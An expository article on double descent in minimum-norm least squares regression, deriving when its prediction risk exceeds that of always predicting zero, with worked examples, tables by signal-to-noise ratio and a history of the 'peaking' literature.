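# When minimum-norm least squares predicts worse than zero: double descent at low signal-to-noise

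## The regression problem and the benchmark of predicting zero

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of other numbers, the features. Least squares, the standard way to estimate the weights, or coefficients, chooses the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors on the observed data. With many more observations than coefficients, this gives one answer, usually a good one. If there are more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce every observed response exactly, including its random error. The usual way to choose among them is minimum-norm least squares, which takes the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

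The error of minimum-norm least squares on new data peaks when the number of observations is close to the number of coefficients and falls on either side, a shape called double descent. The height of the curve depends on how much of the response the features can predict. When they predict little, long stretches of the curve lie above the error of always predicting zero.

### The linear model and its risk

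Each observation pairs a vector x of p features with a response

y = x·β + ε.

Here x·β stands for the sum x₁β₁ + … + xₚβₚ, β is a fixed, unknown vector of true coefficients, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the features. The features also have mean zero, which the analyst can arrange by subtracting their averages. There are n observations, so δ = n/p is the number of observations per coefficient. A model is overparameterised when δ is below 1.

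The simplest exact results are for isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. Variances of uncorrelated terms add, so the predictable part x·β has variance r² = β₁² + … + βₚ², the squared length of β. The response has variance r² + σ², and even someone who knew β could predict only the r² part.

An estimator uses the n observations to compute an estimate β̂ of β. Its risk is the average squared difference between the prediction x·β̂ and the true mean response x·β at a new point x. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) holds the training features fixed, so the average is over the new point and the noise in the training responses. Comparing predictions with the noisy y instead would add σ² to every method's error. For isotropic features, the same addition of variances makes the mean square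 of x·(β̂ − β) equal to the squared length of β̂ − β, so the risk is the expected squared distance between β̂ and β.

### Many exact fits and the shortest one

The smallest example has one observation and two coefficients. Let the input be x = (1, 2) and the response y = 5. An exact fit is any pair (b₁, b₂) with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, such as (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) or (−1, 3). The exact fits form a straight line, and the shortest is the point nearest the origin, (1, 2), with squared length 5. The other three have squared lengths 25, 10 and 10. Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to x, so moving along it from (1, 2) leaves the fitted response at 5 and adds 5t² to the squared length.

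The geometry is the same for any n below p. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023), a tutorial, minimises the length of b subject to xᵢ·b = yᵢ for every observation i. Lagrange multipliers give a solution that is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If X is the n × p matrix whose rows are those inputs and y is the vector of responses, the solution is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In the example, XXᵀ is the number 5, and the formula gives (1, 2)·5/5 = (1, 2).

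The minimum-norm least squares estimator β̂ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, covers both this case and ordinary least squares. Multiplying a coefficient vector by X splits it along perpendicular directions, scales each component by a singular value of X and rotates the result. The pseudoinverse undoes this by dividing by the singular values, except where a singular value is zero and division is impossible, where it puts zero instead. With generic data and n at least p, no singular value is zero and the estimator is ordinary least squares. With n at most p, it fits every training response exactly, including its noise, which is called interpolation. The two regimes meet at the interpolation threshold, n = p.

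Analysts often arrive at this estimator without having chosen it, because gradient descent leads to it. Gradient descent, variants of which train most neural networks, starts from some coefficients and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the squared error falls fastest. For least squares, each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is the sum of the training inputs weighted by their current errors. If the coefficients start at b = 0, they are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs after every step. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues use this fact in a three-line proof. With a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to a least-squares solution, which must lie in the span of the training inputs. The shortest least-squares solution is the only one in that span, because any two solutions differ by a vector perpendicular to every training input, and the only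 such vector in the span is zero.

In the example, a step size of 0.1 takes the coefficients from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and on towards (1, 2), with the training error halving at each step. The endpoint depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), where the prediction is also zero, the same procedure ends at (3, 1), because no step changes the component perpendicular to x. Bös and Opper had already derived the pseudoinverse solution as the endpoint of gradient descent from zero in a linear network in *Dynamics of Training* (1997).

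### Bias and variance

The training responses contain noise, so the estimate is random. If we collected the responses many times at the same inputs, with fresh noise each time, and refitted, the estimates would scatter around an average. For isotropic features, the bias is the squared distance from that average to β, and the variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. (Strictly, this bias is the squared bias, but papers on this subject tend to drop "squared".) The risk is the sum of the two, because the estimates' deviations from their average have mean zero, so the cross term is zero.

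Suppose the true coefficients in the example are (3, 1), so the response is 5 + ε. The estimate is then (1, 2)(5 + ε)/5, which averages (1, 2). The true coefficients differ from this average by (2, −1), so the bias, which is the squared length of that difference, is 5. Noise shifts the estimate by (1, 2)ε/5, and the mean squared length of that shift is σ²/5. The risk is the sum of the two, 5 + σ²/5.

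The bias in this calculation comes from the direction in which the single input did not vary. With n observations and p > n coefficients, there are p − n such directions. According to *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026), minimum-norm least squares recovers the part of β inside the span of the training inputs (up to noise) and sets the rest to zero, so its bias is the part outside that span. The variance equals σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values s of X. Near n = p, X tends to have a very small singular value, and one is enough to make the variance enormous.

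### Predicting zero

The null estimator sets every coefficient to zero, so it predicts zero for every input, or the mean response if the data are not centred. It has no variance because it does not depend on the noise, and its bias is the whole of β. Its risk, called the null risk, is r² for isotropic features. In the example, the null risk is 3² + 1² = 10, while the minimum-norm fit has risk 5 + σ²/5, so predicting zero has lower risk when σ² exceeds 25. This threshold is specific to the example's input and β; the general condition depends on δ and the ratio of r² to σ².

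The null estimator is a natural benchmark because it is available before the analyst sees any data and, without any prior idea of which way β points, is the best guess at that stage. A fit with a higher risk makes worse predictions than the analyst could have made without the data. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) makes the same point about the share of variance that a trained rule explains on new data, which ought to be above zero because otherwise one could simply replace the rule by zero. Beating the null estimator is a minimal requirement and does not by itself make a method good. Training error can't show whether a fit meets this requirement, because an interpolating fit has zero training error whether the responses contain a strong signal or only noise.

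### How strong is the signal?

The null risk is all signal, and the variance of the minimum-norm fit is proportional to the noise. The comparison between them therefore turns on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the predictable part of the response divided by the variance of the noise. For isotropic features SNR = r²/σ². Many readers will have a better feel for R², the share of variance explained. The population R² is the share that the true coefficients explain:

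R² = r²/(r² + σ²) = SNR/(1 + SNR), and conversely SNR = R²/(1 − R²).

| Population R² | SNR | Noise variance per unit of signal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.25 |

At an SNR of 1, the features, used perfectly, would explain half of the variance. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani discussed which SNRs are realistic because an earlier simulation study had used values between about 2 and 10. In their experience, an R² of 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% (an SNR of 0.25) may be more typical, while for financial returns even 2% would be huge. These figures are based on their judgement, not a survey, but if they are roughly right, much of applied regression has an SNR below 1.

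The population R² is also a ceiling on how well any method can predict. The lasso is a form of least squares that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. In their simulation with 200 observations and 100 coefficients, it reached an R² of about 45% when the ceiling was 50%, but only 10% when the ceiling was 20%. The ceiling fell by three fifths, and the lasso's R² fell by more than three quarters.

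### Ridge regression

Ridge regression lies between fitting the training data exactly and predicting zero. It minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector, where the analyst chooses the penalty λ. The solution is (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix. In the example this is (1, 2)·5/(5 + λ), which is half the exact fit at λ = 5. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm fit, which is why that estimator is also called ridgeless regression. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the null estimator. The risk at the best λ is therefore no higher than the risk of either estimator. In neural-network research, the penalty is called weight decay. Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that in a linear network it selects the smallest weight vector that solves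 the training problem and, at the right strength, also suppresses some of the effect of noise in the responses.

### From "peaking" to double descent

Both halves of the double descent curve were known before it had a name. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, dates the first half to 1901 and the Runge phenomenon, in which a high-degree polynomial swings widely between the points it fits. He dates the second half to the 1970s, when numerical analysts had the algorithms to compute pseudoinverses. To show both halves together, he fits polynomials of rising degree by least squares to 51 equally spaced values of the smooth function tanh(10x). The largest error passes ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial first runs through every point, and then falls as the degree rises to 58. The data contain no random noise, and the large error comes from the part of the function that a polynomial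 of the given degree cannot express.

Trefethen wonders whether anyone had put the two halves together before 2019. Loog, Viering and colleagues show in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that several people had. In 1989 Vallet and co-workers trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data, plotted their error against the number of observations, and found double descent. Opper and co-workers supplied a first theory in 1990, showing that in particular settings, as p goes to infinity, the error falls as soon as δ moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin found similar curves on real data by varying the number of features. This early literature called the phenomenon "peaking". According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), it seems to be caused by instability in the fitted model, which a carefully tuned ridge penalty can cure. In statistics,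 Breiman and Freedman derived the risk for Gaussian features with p up to n, as *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) recounts, and later authors added the case p > n.

The term "double descent" comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2019. In one experiment, they fitted minimum-norm least squares to increasing numbers of random nonlinear features of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, then fell below its earlier minimum. They found the same shape with small neural networks and random forests. They suggested that people might have missed it because classical statistics usually assumes a small, fixed set of features, the peak is narrow, and regularisation flattens it. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter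 to correct the claim that researchers had overlooked the effect, but granted that the new experiments went well beyond linear regression.

Belkin and colleagues held n fixed and added features, whereas the physicists of 1989 and 1990 used the ratio n/p. Both approaches give the same curve in δ for the linear model with fixed r² and σ², but they differ in real problems because a new feature can also add information about the response.

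Researchers still study the linear model because its risk curve can be derived exactly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats minimum-norm regression as one of the cleanest solvable cases of double descent. The model also has a more direct link to neural networks, because a very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves approximately like a linear regression on a fixed set of features. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the limiting risk for isotropic features using only standard results about large random matrices, and it depends only on δ, r² and σ².

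## How test error changes with the number of observations

As n and p grow in a fixed ratio δ = n/p, the risk of minimum-norm least squares on isotropic features approaches

r²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ) when δ < 1,

σ²/(δ − 1) when δ > 1.

This is Theorem 1 of Hastie and colleagues, rewritten in δ and joined to an older result for δ above 1. The term with r² is the bias and the terms with σ² are the variance. The bias falls linearly to zero at δ = 1, while the variance grows without limit as δ approaches 1 from either side. For Gaussian features, exact formulas at finite n and p can also be derived in a few steps.

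### Fewer observations than coefficients

Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the estimator β̂ = X⁺y gives

β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The first term is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs, an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional coefficient space. The second is the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the noise in the training responses.

The bias is the squared length of the part of β outside the span of the n observed feature vectors. Independent standard Gaussian features have no preferred direction, so the projection of β onto this span has the same average squared length for every β of length r. If β points along each of the p coordinate axes in turn, the squared lengths of the p projections add up to r² times the trace of the projection matrix X⁺X. This trace equals n, the dimension of the span, so the average squared length is r²n/p and the expected bias is r²(1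 − n/p), or r²(1 − δ) with δ = n/p. With 500 observations and 1,000 coefficients, the projection retains half the squared length of β on average.

The variance is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the sum of that matrix's n diagonal entries. Each entry belongs to one observation and equals 1/d², where d is the distance from its input to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. Those inputs leave p − n + 1 dimensions free, so for Gaussian features d² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite mean otherwise. Each diagonal entry therefore averages 1/(p − n − 1), and the expected variance is

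σ²n/(p − n − 1),

which tends to σ²δ/(1 − δ). Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, proved this as part of a more general formula for fits that use only some of the features.

### More observations than coefficients

Once n reaches p, the training inputs span the whole space. The projection then leaves β unchanged and the bias is zero. The variance is σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and the previous calculation applies with the rows and columns of X swapped, because the columns are p independent Gaussian vectors in n dimensions. The expected variance is

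σ²p/(n − p − 1),

which tends to σ²/(δ − 1). The signal strength r² does not appear. Ordinary least squares makes the same error whether the features explain nearly everything or nothing.

Both variance formulas equal σ² times the smaller of n and p, divided by |n − p| − 1. When n and p differ by at most 1, the expected risk is infinite. Any one training set still gives a finite risk, but very large risks are too common for the average to be finite. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows that, at fixed n and p, the probability that the risk exceeds the bias by more than x falls roughly as x to the power −(|n − p| + 1)/2 when x is large. The average is finite only if this power is below −1. The power is −1/2 when n = p, −1 when they differ by 1, and −3/2 when they differ by 2. Away from the threshold, the average is a good guide to the risk from a single large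 data set, since the probability of exceeding the limiting risk by any fixed amount shrinks roughly as n to the power −|n − p|/2.

### A worked example

This example has p = 1,000 coefficients and r² = σ² = 1, so the true coefficients explain half of the response variance. The exact Gaussian formulas give the following results.

| Observations n | δ | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
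| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 9.09 | 9.19 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 0 | 10.10 | 10.10 |
| 2,001 | 2.001 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Going from 100 observations to 900 multiplies the risk by nine. The risk returns to its level at 100 observations only at about 1,990. Only the last row has a risk below the null risk of 1. The limiting formulas give 9.1 instead of 9.19 at n = 900 and 10 instead of 10.10 at n = 1,100, and they agree with the other rows to within 0.01.

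The length of the estimate follows a similar curve. Hastie and colleagues give the limit of its expected squared length, which in terms of δ is r²δ + σ²δ/(1 − δ) below the threshold and r² + σ²/(δ − 1) above it. In both formulas, the first term is the squared length of the captured part of β and the second is the variance. In the example, the true coefficient vector has squared length 1, while the estimate has squared length 0.21 at n = 100, 1.5 at n = 500, about 10 at n = 900 and about 11 at n = 1,100. The limit diverges at n = p. Although the fit at n = 900 is the shortest exact fit, about nine tenths of its squared length comes from fitting noise.

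### Why the error peaks at n = p

The peak comes from the 1/s² terms in the variance, where s runs over the nonzero singular values of X. Each singular value measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction in coefficient space. Fitting a given amount of noise along that direction requires a coefficient equal to the noise divided by s, so the coefficient is huge when s is close to zero. On the training points, this coefficient multiplies tiny feature values, and the product matches the noise. New inputs vary as much along that direction as along any other, so the same coefficient produces a huge error on them.

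*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) states the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, for the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. For the singular values of X, the law gives a range from |√n − √p| to √n + √p. With p = 1,000, the lower end is 21.6 at n = 100, 9.3 at n = 500 and 1.6 at n = 900. It reaches zero at n = 1,000, then rises to 1.5 at n = 1,100 and 13.1 at n = 2,001. At n = 900 the smallest singular value contributes only about 0.4σ² to a variance of 9.1σ², so most of the variance comes from a group of fairly small values. The extreme errors next to the threshold have a different source. Zhu and Lu trace their slowly falling tail to a single singular value very near zero.

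*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which one more observation creates a small singular value. The example starts with 1,000 coefficients and 999 inputs that are perpendicular to each other, each of length √1000, or about 31.6. Every singular value is then about 31.6, and the variance is about σ². Adding one random Gaussian input lowers the smallest singular value to about 0.7. The new input's squared length is about 1,000, but only about 1 of that lies along the one direction that the other inputs don't span.

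The new fit must match the new response while still matching the other 999, so it can change only the coefficient along the remaining direction. The old fit's prediction misses the new response partly because the fit lacks part of β and partly because of noise. The new response contains noise of variance σ², and the noise already fitted adds about the same variance to the prediction. The coefficient changes by the prediction error divided by the new input's component along the remaining direction. If that component is 1, the variance rises by about 2σ², twice what the first 999 observations contributed together. If it is 0.1, the variance rises by about 200σ², and a standard Gaussian component is within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. The new observation removes only r²/1000 of bias on average.

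Nakkiran extends the argument to any n below p. If the variance is currently Tσ², one more observation adds about σ²(1 + T)/(p − n). The 1 comes from noise in the new response, the T comes from noise already in the fit, and p − n is the average squared length of the part of the new input outside the span of the earlier inputs. In the worked example, each observation removes 0.001 of bias, but it adds about 0.0012 of variance at n = 100 and about 0.1 at n = 900. Treating these steps as continuous gives the differential equation dT/dδ = (1 + T)/(1 − δ). Its solution starting from zero is T = δ/(1 − δ), which matches the limiting variance. The derivation is heuristic because it replaces the random squared length outside the span with its average.

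Far below the threshold, the variance is small because each input has a long component outside the span of the others, so small coefficients can fit its noise. Above the threshold, the fit no longer reproduces the noise exactly. New inputs add variation along directions that earlier inputs barely covered, which increases the small singular values, and the noise starts to average out.

Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica used basic linear algebra in a 2023 lecture note to show that part of this holds for any set of inputs. Up to n = p, the noise part of the estimate is the shortest vector v that solves Xv = ε. Each new observation adds an equation, which can remove solutions but not add them, so the shortest solution can only get longer or stay the same length. The unseen part of β can only shrink or stay the same. From n = p onwards, another observation cannot raise the expected error, provided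 that the inputs span the whole space and the noise has mean zero, constant variance and no correlation between observations. The error in a single data set can still sometimes rise.

Variance need not peak sharply at n = p. When Mattsson and colleagues repeated a simulation with 1,000 coefficients after making the first 1,000 inputs perpendicular to each other, variance rose much less than with independent Gaussian inputs. The formula also gives a low variance in this case. If perpendicular inputs each have squared length p, every singular value is √p and the variance is σ²δ, which is only σ² at the threshold. Independent random inputs give a higher variance because, once there are almost p of them, some combination of them nearly cancels.

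The same account holds on real data. In *Double Descent Demystified*, least squares on three public data sets (life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes) has a sharp spike in test error at n = p, close to where the smallest nonzero singular value is lowest. In separate experiments, the authors deleted the small singular values, projected the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training inputs, and replaced the responses with an exact linear function of the features. Each change alone removed the spike on all three data sets, so the spike needs all three conditions that these changes eliminated. This is stronger evidence than the spike's coincidence with the small singular values. As in Trefethen's polynomial fits, the "noise" need not be random.

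*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) distinguishes the noise a model stores from the noise it expresses. Every exact fit stores all the noise in its training responses, so the amount stored cannot explain why some exact fits predict better than others. Exact fits differ in how much noise they express, meaning how much of it affects predictions at new inputs. For minimum-norm least squares, this expressed noise reduces to the variance term above in a suitable limit. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, test error and expressed noise peaked together, and a small ridge penalty removed both peaks.

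### More data can raise the error

Below the threshold, the slope of the limiting risk in δ is

−r² + σ²/(1 − δ)².

The first term is the bias that extra observations remove, and the second is the variance they add. The risk rises with n once the second term is larger, which happens when δ exceeds 1 − 1/√SNR. The rise starts at δ = 0.5 for an SNR of 4 and at δ = 0.9 for an SNR of 100. At an SNR of 1 or less, the risk rises from the first observation to the threshold.

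A strong signal therefore delays the rise without preventing it. Nakkiran simulated Gaussian features with 1,000 coefficients, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the SNR is 100 and the true coefficients explain 99% of the response variance. Averaged over 50 trials, the test error fell as n grew, rose to a peak at n = 1,000 and fell again, in close agreement with the theory. The exact formula puts the lowest risk before the peak at about 0.19, near n = 900. At n = 990 the risk is 1.11, nearly six times as high and slightly above the null risk of 1, so an analyst with 990 observations would predict better after discarding 90 of them at random. By n = 1,054 the risk is back to 0.19, so the range of n with high risk is narrow when the signal is this strong. In the worked example, where the SNR is 1, that range extends to about twice the number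 of coefficients.

(Nakkiran's bias and variance differ from those used here, because he averages over the training inputs before splitting the risk. His bias is r²(1 − δ)², and the remaining r²δ(1 − δ) goes into the variance. The total is the same.)

*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* reports a similar simulation with 512 coefficients, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, averaged over 30 runs. With a ridge penalty of only 0.00001, the error again falls, rises to a peak at n = p, and then falls. A penalty of 0.1 flattens most of the peak.

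Each extra observation adds a little information about β, which is why the bias falls. Test error still rises because the fit must reproduce each new response exactly and has few free directions left in which to do so.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of Hastie and colleagues assumes that the features are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of some order above 4. This allows non-Gaussian features but rules out very heavy tails. The response must be linear in the features, with independent noise of variance σ². The length r of the coefficient vector β stays fixed as n and p grow, and n/p tends to a limit other than 1. The direction of β is unrestricted, so the result is the same whether the signal is concentrated in a few coefficients or spread across all of them.

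The shape of the feature distribution does not affect the limiting variance, because the variance depends on X only through its singular values. For large matrices with independent entries, the singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law whether the entries are Gaussian, uniform or coin flips. This property is called universality. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* obtains the same limiting risk for independent features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

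A limit theorem does not by itself show how accurate the limit is for a data set of ordinary size. Hastie and colleagues checked theirs by computing risks at n = 200 with Gaussian features, for many values of p and for r² from 1 to 5, and plotting them with the limiting curves. At n = 200 and p = 400, the exact formula gives an expected variance of 1.005σ², compared with a limit of σ². At p = 220 the two are 10.5σ² and 10σ². They also proved, under stronger conditions on the tails and with p/n bounded away from 1, that the approximation error in finite samples is at most of order n to the power −1/7. They expect the true order to be n to the power −1/2.

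Independence between the features matters less than the theorem implies. In the same paper, Hastie and colleagues pass d Gaussian variables through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function with no linear component, then regress on the p outputs. The limiting risk matches that of p Gaussian features. They tested this with n = 200 and d = 100, so several hundred features were all functions of the same 100 variables. For ridge regression with a linear response, *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) also drops the usual requirement that the features be linear combinations of independent variables.

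*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) treats matrices whose independent entries have different variances, including entries that are always zero. Its result for the limiting risk also holds without Gaussian entries, provided that their moments are bounded. The proof covers a penalty that shrinks to zero, and the authors expect the same limit with no penalty. Without equal variances, however, the limit depends on the pattern of variances, and some patterns of zeros make the risk descend more than twice. The single peak at n = p is specific to the isotropic case, and correlated features can also change the curve below the threshold.

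## The exact condition for losing to zero

Minimum-norm least squares loses to the null estimator when its risk exceeds r². Below the threshold, subtracting r² from the limiting risk leaves

δ(σ²/(1 − δ) − r²).

This is positive when 1 − δ is less than σ²/r², which is 1/SNR. Above the threshold the difference is σ²/(δ − 1) − r², which is positive when δ − 1 is less than 1/SNR. Both branches therefore give the same rule: minimum-norm least squares loses to zero exactly when

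|δ − 1| < 1/SNR.

In counts, the fit loses when n is within p/SNR of p. At a distance of exactly p/SNR the two estimators tie.

Hastie and colleagues state the result as three cases in γ = p/n, which match the rule after taking reciprocals. For γ below 1, the fit beats zero if and only if γ < SNR/(SNR + 1), or equivalently δ > 1 + 1/SNR. For γ above 1 and an SNR above 1, it beats zero if and only if γ > SNR/(SNR − 1), or equivalently δ < 1 − 1/SNR. For γ above 1 and an SNR of at most 1, it always loses, because 1 − 1/SNR is then zero or negative and no sample size lies below it. The window in which the fit loses is symmetric around 1 in δ but not in γ. At an SNR of 4, it runs from 0.75 to 1.25 in δ and from 0.8 to 1.33 in γ.

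The rule holds under the same assumptions as the risk formula and applies to the fit without any rescaling. Multiplying all the coefficients by a small enough positive number would bring the risk below r² at any δ other than 1.

### An SNR of 1 or less

At an SNR of 1 or less, the fit predicts worse than zero at every n below p, and even the first observation raises the expected error. By the exact Gaussian formulas, one observation removes r²/p of bias on average and adds σ²/(p − 2) of variance. With p = 1,000 and r² = σ² = 1, it removes 0.001000 and adds 0.001002. At an SNR of 0.25, it adds about four times as much as it removes.

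Later observations do more harm, because each removes the same amount of bias but adds more variance than the one before. The expected risk therefore rises with every added observation until it becomes infinite at n = p − 1. An analyst with fewer observations than coefficients minimizes this estimator's expected risk by using none of the data.

*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) goes beyond average risk by deriving central limit theorems for the risk and using them to build confidence intervals. Comparing these intervals at different sample sizes confirms, under certain assumptions, that more data can hurt.

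Pooling data from two sources need not help either. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) fits one minimum-norm interpolator to the observations of interest and those from a second source, and marks the null risk on two of its risk plots. For most signal strengths, the pooled fit beats zero with some amount of pooled data. At an SNR of 1, it is worse than zero across the whole overparameterised range in both plots.

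As δ = n/p goes to zero, the risk approaches the null risk. For small δ, the risk minus the null risk is about δ(σ² − r²), so the risk approaches its limit from above when the SNR is below 1 and from below when the SNR exceeds 1. (At an SNR of exactly 1 this term vanishes, and the next term, δ²σ², puts the risk slightly above the null risk.) Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020), in *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression*, prove a version of this limit that allows correlated features and doesn't require the response to be linear in them. They replace p with the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix divided by the largest one, which equals p for isotropic features. If the effective rank is a large enough multiple of n, then with high probability the relative difference between the estimator's test error, noise included, and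 that of predicting zero is at most a constant times √(n/effective rank). They conclude that the estimator is not useful in that regime.

In the isotropic linear model, the formula above shows which estimator has the lower test error, which their bound does not. It also shows that the gap is smaller than the bound suggests. The gap is about δ(1 − 2R²) times the response variance, so with 100 coefficients per observation the two test errors differ by at most about 1% of that variance.

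### An SNR above 1

A stronger signal opens a region below the threshold, from δ = 0 to δ = 1 − 1/SNR, where the interpolating fit beats zero. The risk is lowest where the slope in δ is zero, at δ = 1 − 1/√SNR. There 1 − δ equals σ/r, so the bias is rσ and the variance is rσ − σ². The lowest overparameterised risk is their sum,

2rσ − σ² = σ²(2√SNR − 1).

Interpolation in this model can beat zero, but by a wide margin only when there is very little noise. At the best δ, the fit cuts the null risk r² by a fraction δ² = (1 − 1/√SNR)². This cut is 0.2% at an SNR of 1.1, 9% at an SNR of 2, where the true coefficients explain two thirds of the response variance, and 25% at an SNR of 4. It reaches 81% only at an SNR of 100.

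Between the best point and the edge of the window, the fit still predicts better than zero, but adding data makes it worse. With an SNR of 4 and 1,000 coefficients, this happens between 500 and 750 observations.

### Observations per coefficient

The upper end of the window is simpler in terms of the population R². Since 1/SNR equals 1/R² − 1, the condition δ > 1 + 1/SNR becomes δ > 1/R², or

n × R² > p.

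Ordinary least squares predicts better than zero only if the number of observations times R², the share of variance that the true coefficients explain, exceeds the number of coefficients. When there are fewer observations than coefficients, minimum-norm least squares predicts better than zero only if δ, the number of observations per coefficient, is less than 2 − 1/R². This is possible only if R² is above 50%.

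| Population R² | SNR | The fit loses to zero when n/p is |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | below 50 |
| 10% | 0.11 | below 10 |
| 20% | 0.25 | below 5 |
| 50% | 1 | below 2 |
| 80% | 4 | between 0.75 and 1.25 |
| 95% | 19 | between 0.95 and 1.05 |

With an R² of 10%, least squares therefore needs more than ten observations per coefficient to predict better than zero. With an R² of 20%, which Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani thought might be typical of noisy observational data, it needs more than five. The required number grows without limit as R² approaches zero.

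The number of observations least squares needs to beat zero depends on the total number of features, including useless ones. Suppose ten features explain 10% of the variance. Least squares on those ten beats zero once there are slightly more than 100 observations. If the analyst adds 90 features with true coefficients of zero, R² stays at 10%, but least squares now needs about 1,000 observations.

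Equivalently, least squares predicts better than zero when the true R² exceeds the share of variance that a regression on p features would explain in pure noise. That share is p/n on average, because the regression projects n noise terms onto a p-dimensional space.

The fit on the training data gives no warning at the break-even point. With an R² of 10% and ten observations per coefficient, least squares explains about 19% of the variance in the training responses and none on new data. The measure for new data is the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared test error to that of a benchmark, here predicting zero. For ordinary least squares it is approximately

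1 − (1 − R²) × n/(n − p).

With a population R² of 10%, this gives an out-of-sample R² of −12.5% at five observations per coefficient, zero at ten and 5.3% at twenty. Reaching 5%, half the population value, takes nineteen observations per coefficient, nearly twice as many as it takes to match a prediction of zero.

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) develops formulas of this kind for planning how much data a prediction study needs. It also shows that the usual equality between R² and the squared correlation of predictions with responses fails out of sample. A squared correlation can't be negative, so it can't show that a model predicts worse than zero.

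The upper limit doesn't depend on the features being uncorrelated. When n exceeds p, replacing the features with invertible linear combinations of them leaves least-squares predictions unchanged. Hastie and colleagues accordingly give a limiting risk of σ²/(δ − 1) for any feature covariance whose smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. The null risk is then the variance of x·β instead of r², and the condition n × R² > p still applies. The lower limit can change with correlation, because correlation affects which of the exact fits has the smallest norm.

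### Three signal strengths with 1,000 coefficients

The table gives the limiting risk of minimum-norm least squares divided by the null risk, for p = 1,000. Values above 1 mean that predicting zero is better.

| Observations n | SNR 0.25 | SNR 1 | SNR 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 12.25 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 900 | 36.1 | 9.10 | 2.35 |
| 1,250 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
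| 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

At an SNR of 0.25, the fit predicts worse than zero until n reaches 5,000. With 2,000 observations and 1,000 coefficients, its risk is four times the null risk. This is an ordinary regression with a unique solution and no interpolation, and most analysts would not consider its sample size extreme.

At an SNR of 1, the fit predicts worse than zero until n = 2,000. Below the threshold, the gap is small at first, only 1% with 100 observations, so a simulation limited to very small n might show the two methods as equal.

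At an SNR of 4, the fit predicts worse than zero only between 750 and 1,250 observations. With σ² = 1, the null risk is 4, and the lowest overparameterised risk is 3, at n = 500. At that point, half of β's squared length lies outside the span of the inputs, which adds a bias of 2, and fitted noise adds a variance of 1. At n = 750, the bias has fallen to 1 and the variance has risen to 3, so the risk equals the null risk.

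### The correction for finite samples

For Gaussian features the exact expected risk gives the condition

|n − p| − 1 < p/SNR.

The window is one observation wider at each end than under the limiting rule. At an SNR of 4, the ties move from 750 and 1,250 to 749 and 1,251. At an SNR of 1, the tie is at 2,001. In terms of R², the upper condition becomes n > p/R² + 1.

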